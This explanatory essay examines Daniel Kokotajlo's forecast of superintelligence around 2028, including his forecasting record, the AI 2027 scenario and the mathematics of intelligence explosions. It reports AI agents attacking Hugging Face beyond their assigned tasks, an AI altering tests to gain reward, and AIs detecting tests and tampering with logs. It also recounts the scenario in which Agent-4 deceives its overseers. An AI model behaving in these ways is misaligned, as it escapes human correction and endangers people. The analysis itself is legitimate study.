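# Daniel Kokotajlo's October 2026 warning of superintelligence around 2028 and a 70% chance of catastrophe

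## Who Daniel Kokotajlo is and what he said in October 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known AI forecasters. He leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In an October 2026 interview, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, could arrive around 2028. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% and said that a struggle for power drives the AI race.

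The outlet and exact wording of that interview remain unclear. It may have been a new conversation or late coverage of his 13 July 2026 appearance on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Peter Sobat reposted what appears to be the July episode's description, which gives the same 70% figure and says that superintelligence could come before the end of the decade. An automatic summary on the site Summify adds that some people in the industry expect it as early as 2027 or 2028.

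The overlap does not settle the matter, because Kokotajlo was telling many audiences much the same thing that autumn. In mid-September he called for AI development to be essentially shut down, according to n-tv's *Ex-OpenAI-Forscher fordert Stopp der KI-Entwicklung* (2026). At the end of the month he appeared in video interviews from the organisation Palisade Research, where he said that superintelligent AI could have godlike power and that nobody should build it while nobody knows how to control it, according to InternetUA's *Дослідники ШІ попередили про ризик вимирання людства через надінтелект* (2026). On 30 September he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. The October claims summarise that position, and the reasoning behind them is easiest to follow in his five-minute statement to the senators, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026).

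### From OpenAI to the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, after studying philosophy and working for small research groups concerned with the long-run effects of AI. At OpenAI he worked on forecasting and governance, which are separate from training the models. He told the senators that part of his job was to forecast the future of AI. Industriemagazin's *OpenAI-Aussteiger Kokotajlo* describes him as a former governance researcher, meaning that he worked on the rules and institutions under which companies and states develop AI.

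Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He later said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and wanted to speak more freely about the industry. GZERO Media's *AI superintelligence is coming. Should we be worried?* reports that he warned OpenAI was ignoring safety concerns and avoiding oversight as it raced ahead.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements, and OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the clause embarrassed him. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise. According to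 the text that Sobat reposted, Kokotajlo gave up $2 million. More precisely, he risked losing it, at a time when he had no reason to think OpenAI would drop the policy.

In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

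Kokotajlo raised the same worry about secrecy in the Senate two years later. He complained that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents with rogue AI agents, and had six days on OpenAI's premises to do it.

After leaving OpenAI, he founded the AI Futures Project, which became widely known in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. His co-authors included Thomas Larsen, a former head of the Center for AI Policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who introduced the team in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point the team wrote down what it thought was most likely to happen next. A scenario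 built this way can be the best single guess and still be improbable as a whole. If ten steps in a row each have an 80% chance, all ten come true only about 11% of the time.

This history is a good reason to listen to him. Someone who risks $2 million to keep his right to speak probably believes what he then says, and he saw from the inside how a leading company weighed safety against speed. He also isn't paid by an AI lab. By contrast, Mary Phuong of Google told viewers of the Palisade interviews to treat her words critically because a lab pays her salary, according to InternetUA.

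The history bears much less on whether superintelligence will come around 2028, since sincere people can make bad forecasts. His inside knowledge of OpenAI ends in April 2024, several generations of models ago, and he now leads an organisation that depends to some degree on public interest in the dangers he describes. His forecasting record is better evidence than his resignation, and one of his forecasts, from 2021, did well enough to earn him a reputation in the field. But his colleague Alexander wrote that the team had no illusions of being "as lucky as last time", and Kokotajlo told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that the future is hard to predict and that he might be wrong.

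### What the terms mean

Kokotajlo defined superintelligence for the senators as AI that is better than the best people in every field, while also being faster and cheaper. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would have to design chips better than the best engineers and also argue a case better than the best trial lawyer. Speed and cost matter because they affect how quickly such a system could change the world. If it cost more to run than the experts' salaries, it would change the world slowly, while a cheap one could run in many copies at once.

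Full automation of AI research comes before superintelligence and is easy to confuse with it. It means that AI systems do all the research without people, including choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Kokotajlo said the leading companies have automated almost all of the coding and are only starting on the rest. He compared people at these companies today to managers with AI employees. After full automation, they would be more like a board of directors over a company made up entirely of AIs, and they would depend on explanations the AIs wrote for them.

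Kokotajlo told the senators there was about a 50% chance that research would be automated by the end of 2028, with superintelligence coming after that. The end of 2028 is therefore roughly his median date, the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The other half of the probability covers later years and the chance that it never happens, and two forecasters with the same median can differ greatly over how that half is spread. One may expect the event by 2032 at the latest, while the other thinks it could easily take until 2050.

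The October claim, as reported, was that superintelligence could arrive around 2028. This is looser than a median, since "could" might mean an even chance or a one-in-ten chance. Kokotajlo was more definite in a late November debate with the researcher Ege Erdil. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

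Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to repair software by rewarding it whenever the software passes its tests. The system may learn to repair software, but it may also learn to alter the tests, which earns the same reward. Kokotajlo gave a recent example in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He said the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and carried it out anyway.

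Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems that hold power. This is worse than misalignment in a system that its operators can still switch off and repair. For example, a company might discover that its AI has been falsifying reports for months, when the AI already administers the servers, keeps the security logs and has placed copies of itself elsewhere. The staff may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to fix it. Kokotajlo uses "catastrophe" to mean a very large disaster in which AI systems take control. Human extinction is only one form of it, but publicity for the July episode treated the 70% as a chance of extinction.

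Kokotajlo's 70% expresses a degree of belief. It can't be a frequency, like the survival rate for an operation, because nobody can count civilisations that built superintelligence. One way to give such a number a meaning is to compare it with a lottery in which a ball is drawn blindly from an urn of 100 balls, 70 of them red. A person whose degree of belief in some event is 70% would be equally happy with a ticket that pays if the event happens and one that pays if the ball is red.

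A single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, since either outcome was possible. People can test a forecaster over many forecasts by checking whether the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. No such series exists for a catastrophe of this kind, and one that ended human control might leave nobody able to check the forecast. People therefore have to judge the number by the argument behind it.

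### How the three claims connect

That argument starts with the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Kokotajlo told the senators that each is trying to reach superintelligence before the other, and that they plan to get there by automating AI research. A company that stopped for a year to examine its systems would give its rival a year to gain ground, so both put their resources into speed. He cited recent estimates that both companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing that share to about 10%.

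He expects superintelligence to follow soon after a company fully automates its AI research. Such a company, he expects, would run hundreds of thousands of research agents, hundreds of times as many as the thousand or so that attacked Hugging Face. If those agents find better ways to build AI, the next generation would be more capable and would find further improvements sooner. His date for superintelligence therefore depends largely on when he expects full automation, which is why that forecast matters so much to his warning.

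Haste then harms alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo thinks the field is still closer to psychology than to engineering, and that companies used to moving fast are prone to think they have solved a problem when they have only patched it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, also says that the race leaves too little time to get alignment right.

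He also expects misalignment to become harder to notice. AI systems are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave in a new situation. For a few years researchers have been able to follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, but he believes this period is ending. AI systems are also becoming better than people at hacking, so a misaligned one might be able to tamper with the records that would expose it. Full automation makes all of this worse, because each generation of AI would build the next. An unnoticed flaw in one generation could shape the goals of its successors, and the people in charge would have only AI-written explanations of what was going on.

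Someone can accept one step and reject the next. They may agree that AI will soon do all AI research but doubt that progress would then speed up much, because experiments still need chips and time. Or they may accept that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 but expect it to behave well. Patel reports that in the November debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance of an early intelligence explosion, but also about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

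As reported, the 70% chance of catastrophe has no date. If superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a catastrophe that depends on it can have at most an even chance of happening by then, not a 70% chance. The longer-term forecast is still very grim. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 90% chance of ever being built. A 70% overall chance of catastrophe would then require about a 78% chance if it is built (0.7 / 0.9).

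The claim about power is different because it concerns motives. The pressure on safety work would be much the same whether companies raced for profit or because each feared that a less careful rival would get there first. The motive matters more for what could stop the race. A company that races out of fear has reason to welcome a rule that slows all its competitors equally, while one that wants the power for itself has reason to support the rule in public and work against it in private.

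## How his dates have moved since 2021 and how his forecasts have scored

Kokotajlo has published two long forecasts that people can now check against events, one in 2021 and one in 2025. He has also given dates for some kind of very advanced AI about a dozen times. The two forecasts have been mostly accurate. The dates are harder to judge because none has arrived yet and they refer to different milestones.

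### What he predicted in 2021

In August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an invented history of the next five years. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could think of, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was mostly right about the technology. He wrote that companies would tune their language models into chatbots, that the hype would be "insane" by 2023, and that revenue would repay the cost of training within about a year. After that, he thought, making models bigger would matter less than letting them work longer before they answered. They would write notes to themselves, now called chain of thought, and work in organised groups, which he called bureaucracies and people now call agent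 frameworks. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026, and they arrived at about that time. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the real number is over a billion.

Some of Kokotajlo's predictions had the wrong year or the wrong mechanism. Astral Codex Ten noted that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected it in 2024. AI also beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, three years earlier than he predicted. The game mattered to his scenario because he expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research problems. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier in Asterisk's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that this part was "totally wrong".

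His larger misses concern politics and chip factories. Much of the essay describes AI propaganda, which he expected to split the internet by 2026 into four territories, each with its own censorship. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the true effect of propaganda is hard to measure. The essay also has Harris winning the 2024 election. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. Collier suggested to him that people who predict early dates for AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He replied that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society, and that chip factories were only one case, which is too few to show a bias either way.

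This record should be discounted somewhat because Kokotajlo did much of the scoring himself, and parts of the essay are too vague to score, as he concedes about the factories. People also reread this essay because it did well, and have forgotten most of the others. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Still, a story this detailed had many chances to be wrong, and it got the sequence of technical steps right.

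The essay that earned Kokotajlo his reputation also stops just before the part that resembles his October warning. In a note he added after ChatGPT came out, he explained that his median had been about 2029 when he wrote the essay, and that AI systems took over in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He suspected that readers who expected nothing dramatic for twenty years had accepted the story without noticing where it was going.

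### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 he and his co-authors used the same method for *AI 2027* and included many more numbers. The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. By late 2025 OpenBrain is focusing on AI that speeds up AI research, and in early 2026 these systems take over much of its coding. In mid-2026 the Chinese government brings its AI companies into one national effort. Late that year AI begins to replace some workers, including junior programmers. Early in 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's best model.

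In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, only faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By September its Agent-4 system meets the same standard for all of AI research, and OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies. The human staff can barely follow the work. They find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and means to build a successor that serves its own goals. Someone leaks the finding to the press, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

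The scenario has two endings, which split at that decision. In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears that China is only months behind. Agent-4 builds a superintelligent successor loyal to itself, people hand it more and more of government and industry, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and goes back to systems whose written reasoning people can read. These lead to a superintelligence that does what its overseers want, and humanity survives with a small group of people holding enormous power. This more hopeful ending was written second, from roughly the same premises, and was not offered as a recommendation.

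Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published. They kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year, which can come earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, and 16% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years and never. No single year is more likely than 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until the end of 2028. The scenario's title could not show this distinction, and many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction.

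### How the scenario has done so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, the team compared actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted. A score of 1 means progress on schedule, and 0.5 means half the speed. They averaged the scores within categories and then across them, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. This gave their headline figure of about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

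The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than in the scenario. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the scenario, but the team judged that the top American companies were at most two months apart.

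Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The team used a stricter 80% threshold. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory their 2025 model should have produced, but only 0.66 times as fast as the one on their published graph, which contained an error. To their credit, they disclosed the error, but the lower figure is still the right one for judging the forecast they published.

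In August the team scored the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of its pace, with 75% as the working figure. They had dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 computing predictions from the list, so the February and August figures are not quite comparable. They counted the Chinese national effort as a miss and said that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached OpenBrain's level of security at that point in the story. The estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

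No fully independent grading has settled how accurate the predictions were. *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone unconnected to the AI 2027 team, grades them from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", but its author uses the team's own marks as one of several reference points. If the 75% figure is about right, it is a good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. As in 2021, the predictions about technology were more accurate than those about politics.

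### The dates he has given

Kokotajlo's dates refer to four milestones. The first is full automation of coding, when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, although people still direct the research. The second is full automation of AI research. The team's nearest equivalent is the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. The third is top-expert AI, which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the fourth is superintelligence, which is much better than those experts.

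| When he gave it | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Very advanced AI, not further defined | Median about 2029 |
| April 2025 | Top-expert AI | Median 2028; 2027 the most likely year |
| November 2025 | Top-expert AI, loosely | Around 2030 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median late 2029 |
| January 2026 (press coverage) | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median mid-2028 |
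| July 2026 | Superintelligence | Median 2029, perhaps 2028 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median end of 2028 |
| 30 September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| October 2026 | Superintelligence | Could arrive around 2028 |
| 10 November 2026 (whole team) | Full automation of AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| 27 November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

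Only dates for the same milestone can be compared. His median for the automation of coding moved about a year and a half earlier between December 2025 and April 2026. His median for the automation of research stayed at the end of 2028 through August and September, then jumped forward by about a year. His July and October dates for superintelligence are roughly consistent, but the July date is the least firmly documented in the table, and the October date isn't a median.

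The 2034 date probably wasn't Kokotajlo's. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* presented it as the revised outlook, as did other coverage that month. It fits the views of his colleague Eli Lifland, who then expected full automation of coding in early 2032 and superintelligence about two years later. The team's public forecasting model used Lifland's settings by default. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied to the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the team made Kokotajlo's settings the default to reduce the confusion.

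A change in assumptions also makes the older and newer dates harder to compare. Since August 2026 the team's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before that, the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown, so some of the older dates may be later for that reason alone.

Kokotajlo gave reasons for most of the changes. In November 2025 he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". That year the team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, and experienced programmers in a METR trial had worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The December date came from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress.

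The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move to earlier dates. New models had kept up a fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation of coding would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so a fair part of the shift came from his personal judgment about what full automation requires.

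In August he used a new method, based on how much faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies. He estimated that the speed-up was 2x, that the part above 1x was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at about 20x. The part above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation around May 2028. Methods based on revenue and on time horizons produced nearly the same answer, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weak evidence, since he chose the inputs to all three himself. The team acknowledged that its existing views might have biased such choices, though it tried not to look at the results while making them.

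The abrupt November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI accounting for most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, his August forecast erred badly on the slow side. A single miss like this could be bad luck, but his ranges may also be too narrow.

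### Whether a moving date can be tested

Nearly all the dates Kokotajlo has given since 2021 fall between 2027 and 2030, though they are for different milestones. Over that time, the distance to them has shrunk from about eight years to one or two. His record therefore does not seem to fit the common complaint that such forecasts can never be wrong because the date moves whenever it comes near.

Kokotajlo defends his changing dates by saying that a forecast should follow the evidence. That is right, but the direction of revisions should also be hard to predict, because a forecaster who expects to choose a later date next month should choose it now. Kokotajlo passes this test reasonably well, since his dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Other forecasters also underestimated progress this year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that her January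 forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative by early March.

The size of the revisions is more worrying. If a median moves by a year in a few weeks, it was probably not well supported to begin with, or the forecaster gave the new evidence too much weight. Critics of the November update are split between these two explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with its direction but thought many people were only catching up with things they should have accepted months before. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He points out that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, so someone who expects progress to stall between that and superintelligence learns nothing from it about when superintelligence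 will arrive. This seems right, and it matters because the October warning is about superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their dates partly on calculations, but they also rely heavily on judgment. In April 2026 Lifland's median for the automation of coding was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's, although they work together and built the same model.

Some of the claims can be tested soon. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion during 2026. The team's 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, has AI completing coding tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. The claim about 2027 will be harder to test. If full automation doesn't happen that year, a forecast of "slightly more likely than not" will be only mildly wrong. The forecast also doesn't apply if companies or governments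 slow development down, and the milestone depends on what a company would rather do without, which outsiders can't easily observe. Repeated misses on dated, measurable predictions would count against him much more clearly than 2027 passing without full automation.

### From good trend forecasts to an unprecedented event

When Collier asked how much his 2021 record should make people trust AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the 2021 essay described a progression from systems that predict text to systems that generate it, then to chain of thought, then to agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but contains more such transitions, including entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion itself, so he thinks it is probably harder to get right.

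Collier was more sceptical, and said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo replied that economists who applied this rule two hundred years ago would have disbelieved everything that has happened since. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they were not about to live through an Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo agreed. Both points are right, so the rule doesn't help much. It nearly always works but fails in the cases that matter most, and only an argument about causes can show whether this is one of them.

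His record supports some parts of the warning better than others. It is good evidence that he understands what AI companies will try next and roughly how long it will take them. It is weak evidence about how governments will behave. Both of his long forecasts did worst on that subject, and the two endings of AI 2027 depend on a decision by officials who fear China. His record provides almost no evidence about what a superintelligent system would do, since nobody has ever observed one.

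The likely size of the error also differs. If Kokotajlo expects something in two years and progress runs at 65 to 75% of the pace he imagined, as it did in the two gradings, it arrives eight to thirteen months late. That would make little difference to anyone preparing for it. But this assumes the process he describes does occur and only takes longer. If automated research doesn't speed itself up as he expects, the error could be decades. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has watched the same trends, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel. He doubts that AI systems could keep improving AI at great speed with a fixed supply of chips.

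## The theory that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence

Nobody has yet run an AI company without human researchers, so there is no direct evidence of how fast one would progress. Kokotajlo bases his view that it would soon produce superintelligence on an argument and on models that quantify it. The core of the argument is simple mathematics, and the predicted speed depends mostly on one quantity that nobody knows well.

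### The steps of the argument

The argument begins with coding. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Kokotajlo extrapolates that trend to estimate when it will write all of it. But he also has to judge how capable an AI must be before a company could do without programmers.

AI then takes over the rest of the research. The hardest part is what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which means setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Forecasting AI's research taste also relies on extrapolation, but from much less data, because people have measured coding ability for years and have only begun to measure taste.

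The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because its results can be checked. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he compares AI research with mathematics, where AI could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Mathematicians also want new theories, which AI has hardly begun to supply, but AI companies mostly want changes that make training measurably more efficient, which a system that persistently tries thousands of ideas can find.

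A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define a measure that an AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. That is a fair answer for much of today's research, but it is less convincing for deciding which large, expensive project to start, since the result may take months to come in.

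The next step in the theory is that research speeds up. Kokotajlo told Patel that progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot after full automation. This step is an assumption about how much progress extra research effort produces, and the equation below shows what it requires.

Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove the remaining weaknesses of current systems fairly quickly. These systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and they learn little from experience once they are in use. In December 2025 he wrote about the AI Futures Project's model and called these two weaknesses the most plausible obstacles. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the field had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. He also doubted that companies had to solve either problem before automating research, since much larger versions of current systems might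 be enough. His expectation of quick solutions is an assumption too. It is reasonable if the problems mainly need more researchers, but much less so if they need years of slow experiments.

In the last step, AI that is superhuman at AI research becomes superhuman at everything else. Patel expects this because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for images. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, likewise thinks that a system trained entirely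 inside a data centre could be very hard for people to compete with or control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are good reasons to expect broad gains, but they do not establish that the gains would extend to every field, which the definition of superintelligence requires.

### The feedback equation

A software-only intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, with the supply of chips roughly fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that automated research could cause such an explosion because its feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

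Software efficiency is the amount of capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has done so far, measured for example in researcher-years. Each time cumulative effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). It has to grow by the same factor for the next doubling, but from a larger base, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. This is how diminishing returns enter the equation. After full automation, however, AI does the work, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the last:

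2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 2, the factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes three. The infinite series of doublings takes only 3.4 times as long as the first, or about 20 months. At that point efficiency in the idealised model becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality because algorithms have limits. r would also fall as researchers used up the easier improvements. The result implies only that progress would get very fast until something outside the equation stopped it.

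With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about eight months and the third almost eleven. The AI research workforce still grows, but the problems get harder at a faster rate. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, would take 27 years, compared with 20 months when r is 2. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

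### What a fixed supply of chips changes

The equation so far includes only thinking, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore included both thinking, which grows in proportion to software efficiency, and computing power for experiments, which stays constant. They also assumed that half of recent AI progress had come from more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stops growing, software has to improve at twice its recent rate to keep overall progress at the same pace.

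Suppose research output is the square root of the product of workforce and chips, so that the two count equally. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the workforce raises output only 1.41 times, and the factor becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2). The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Factor if only the workforce matters | Time for ten doublings | Factor if fixed chips matter equally | Time for ten doublings |
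|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years | 1.41 | 37 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | 1.90 | Over 300 years |

Under this rule, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. An r of exactly 2, which gave an explosion before, now gives only steady progress. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, so that extra researchers added nothing, progress would slow down whatever the value of r.

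Chips may not be such a firm limit, though. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If an experiment needs half as many chips, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same supply. A company with a vast AI workforce could also shift to research that needs more thought and fewer chips, or choose its experiments better. The main objection is that some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so a company must sometimes test them on large models anyway.

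### What people have estimated for r

Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which spans the threshold. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software-only explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A commenter on their LessWrong forum post worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The worry is reasonable because a range this wide is compatible with almost any outcome, so both percentages depend heavily on how likely the modellers considered each value in the range.

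The AI 2027 team used higher values of r in its model of the period after automated coding, 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. At those values, each doubling takes 0.64 or 0.78 times as long as the one before. The team worked backwards to r from guesses about how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, a method the AI Futures Project later described as crude.

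In December 2025, the team instead asked whether better research taste alone could sustain an explosion, with no extra chips and no further gains in coding. Taste matters because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of the same chips. With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, equivalent to an r of about 0.79. But the settings were very uncertain. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, roughly the r = 2 case above.

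Within eight months, the people most associated with the theory had gone from assuming an explosion to judging it less likely than not on this test. The test leaves out growth in computing power and the remaining help from automated coding, both of which would speed up progress. Kokotajlo also thinks research taste improves faster than Lifland thinks it does, which makes acceleration more likely under his settings. The estimates all rely on past research by people and past trends in AI, which may not be a good guide to a workforce unlike any that has existed.

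### The dispute over the first timelines model

A model also has to forecast when the feedback begins. For AI 2027, the team extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level of a superhuman coder. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of their probability. On this curve, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and every later doubling takes 10% less time. As in the r = 2 case, the doubling times have a finite sum, 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. That date doesn't depend on the starting value, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters gave little justification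 for the 10%, and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

Titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research went at about 0.6 of the reference speed in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. That is a far bigger change than the 3 to 30% that one of the forecasters believed AI tools had contributed. In another part of the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but their simulation code used their own guesses instead of the curve. Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

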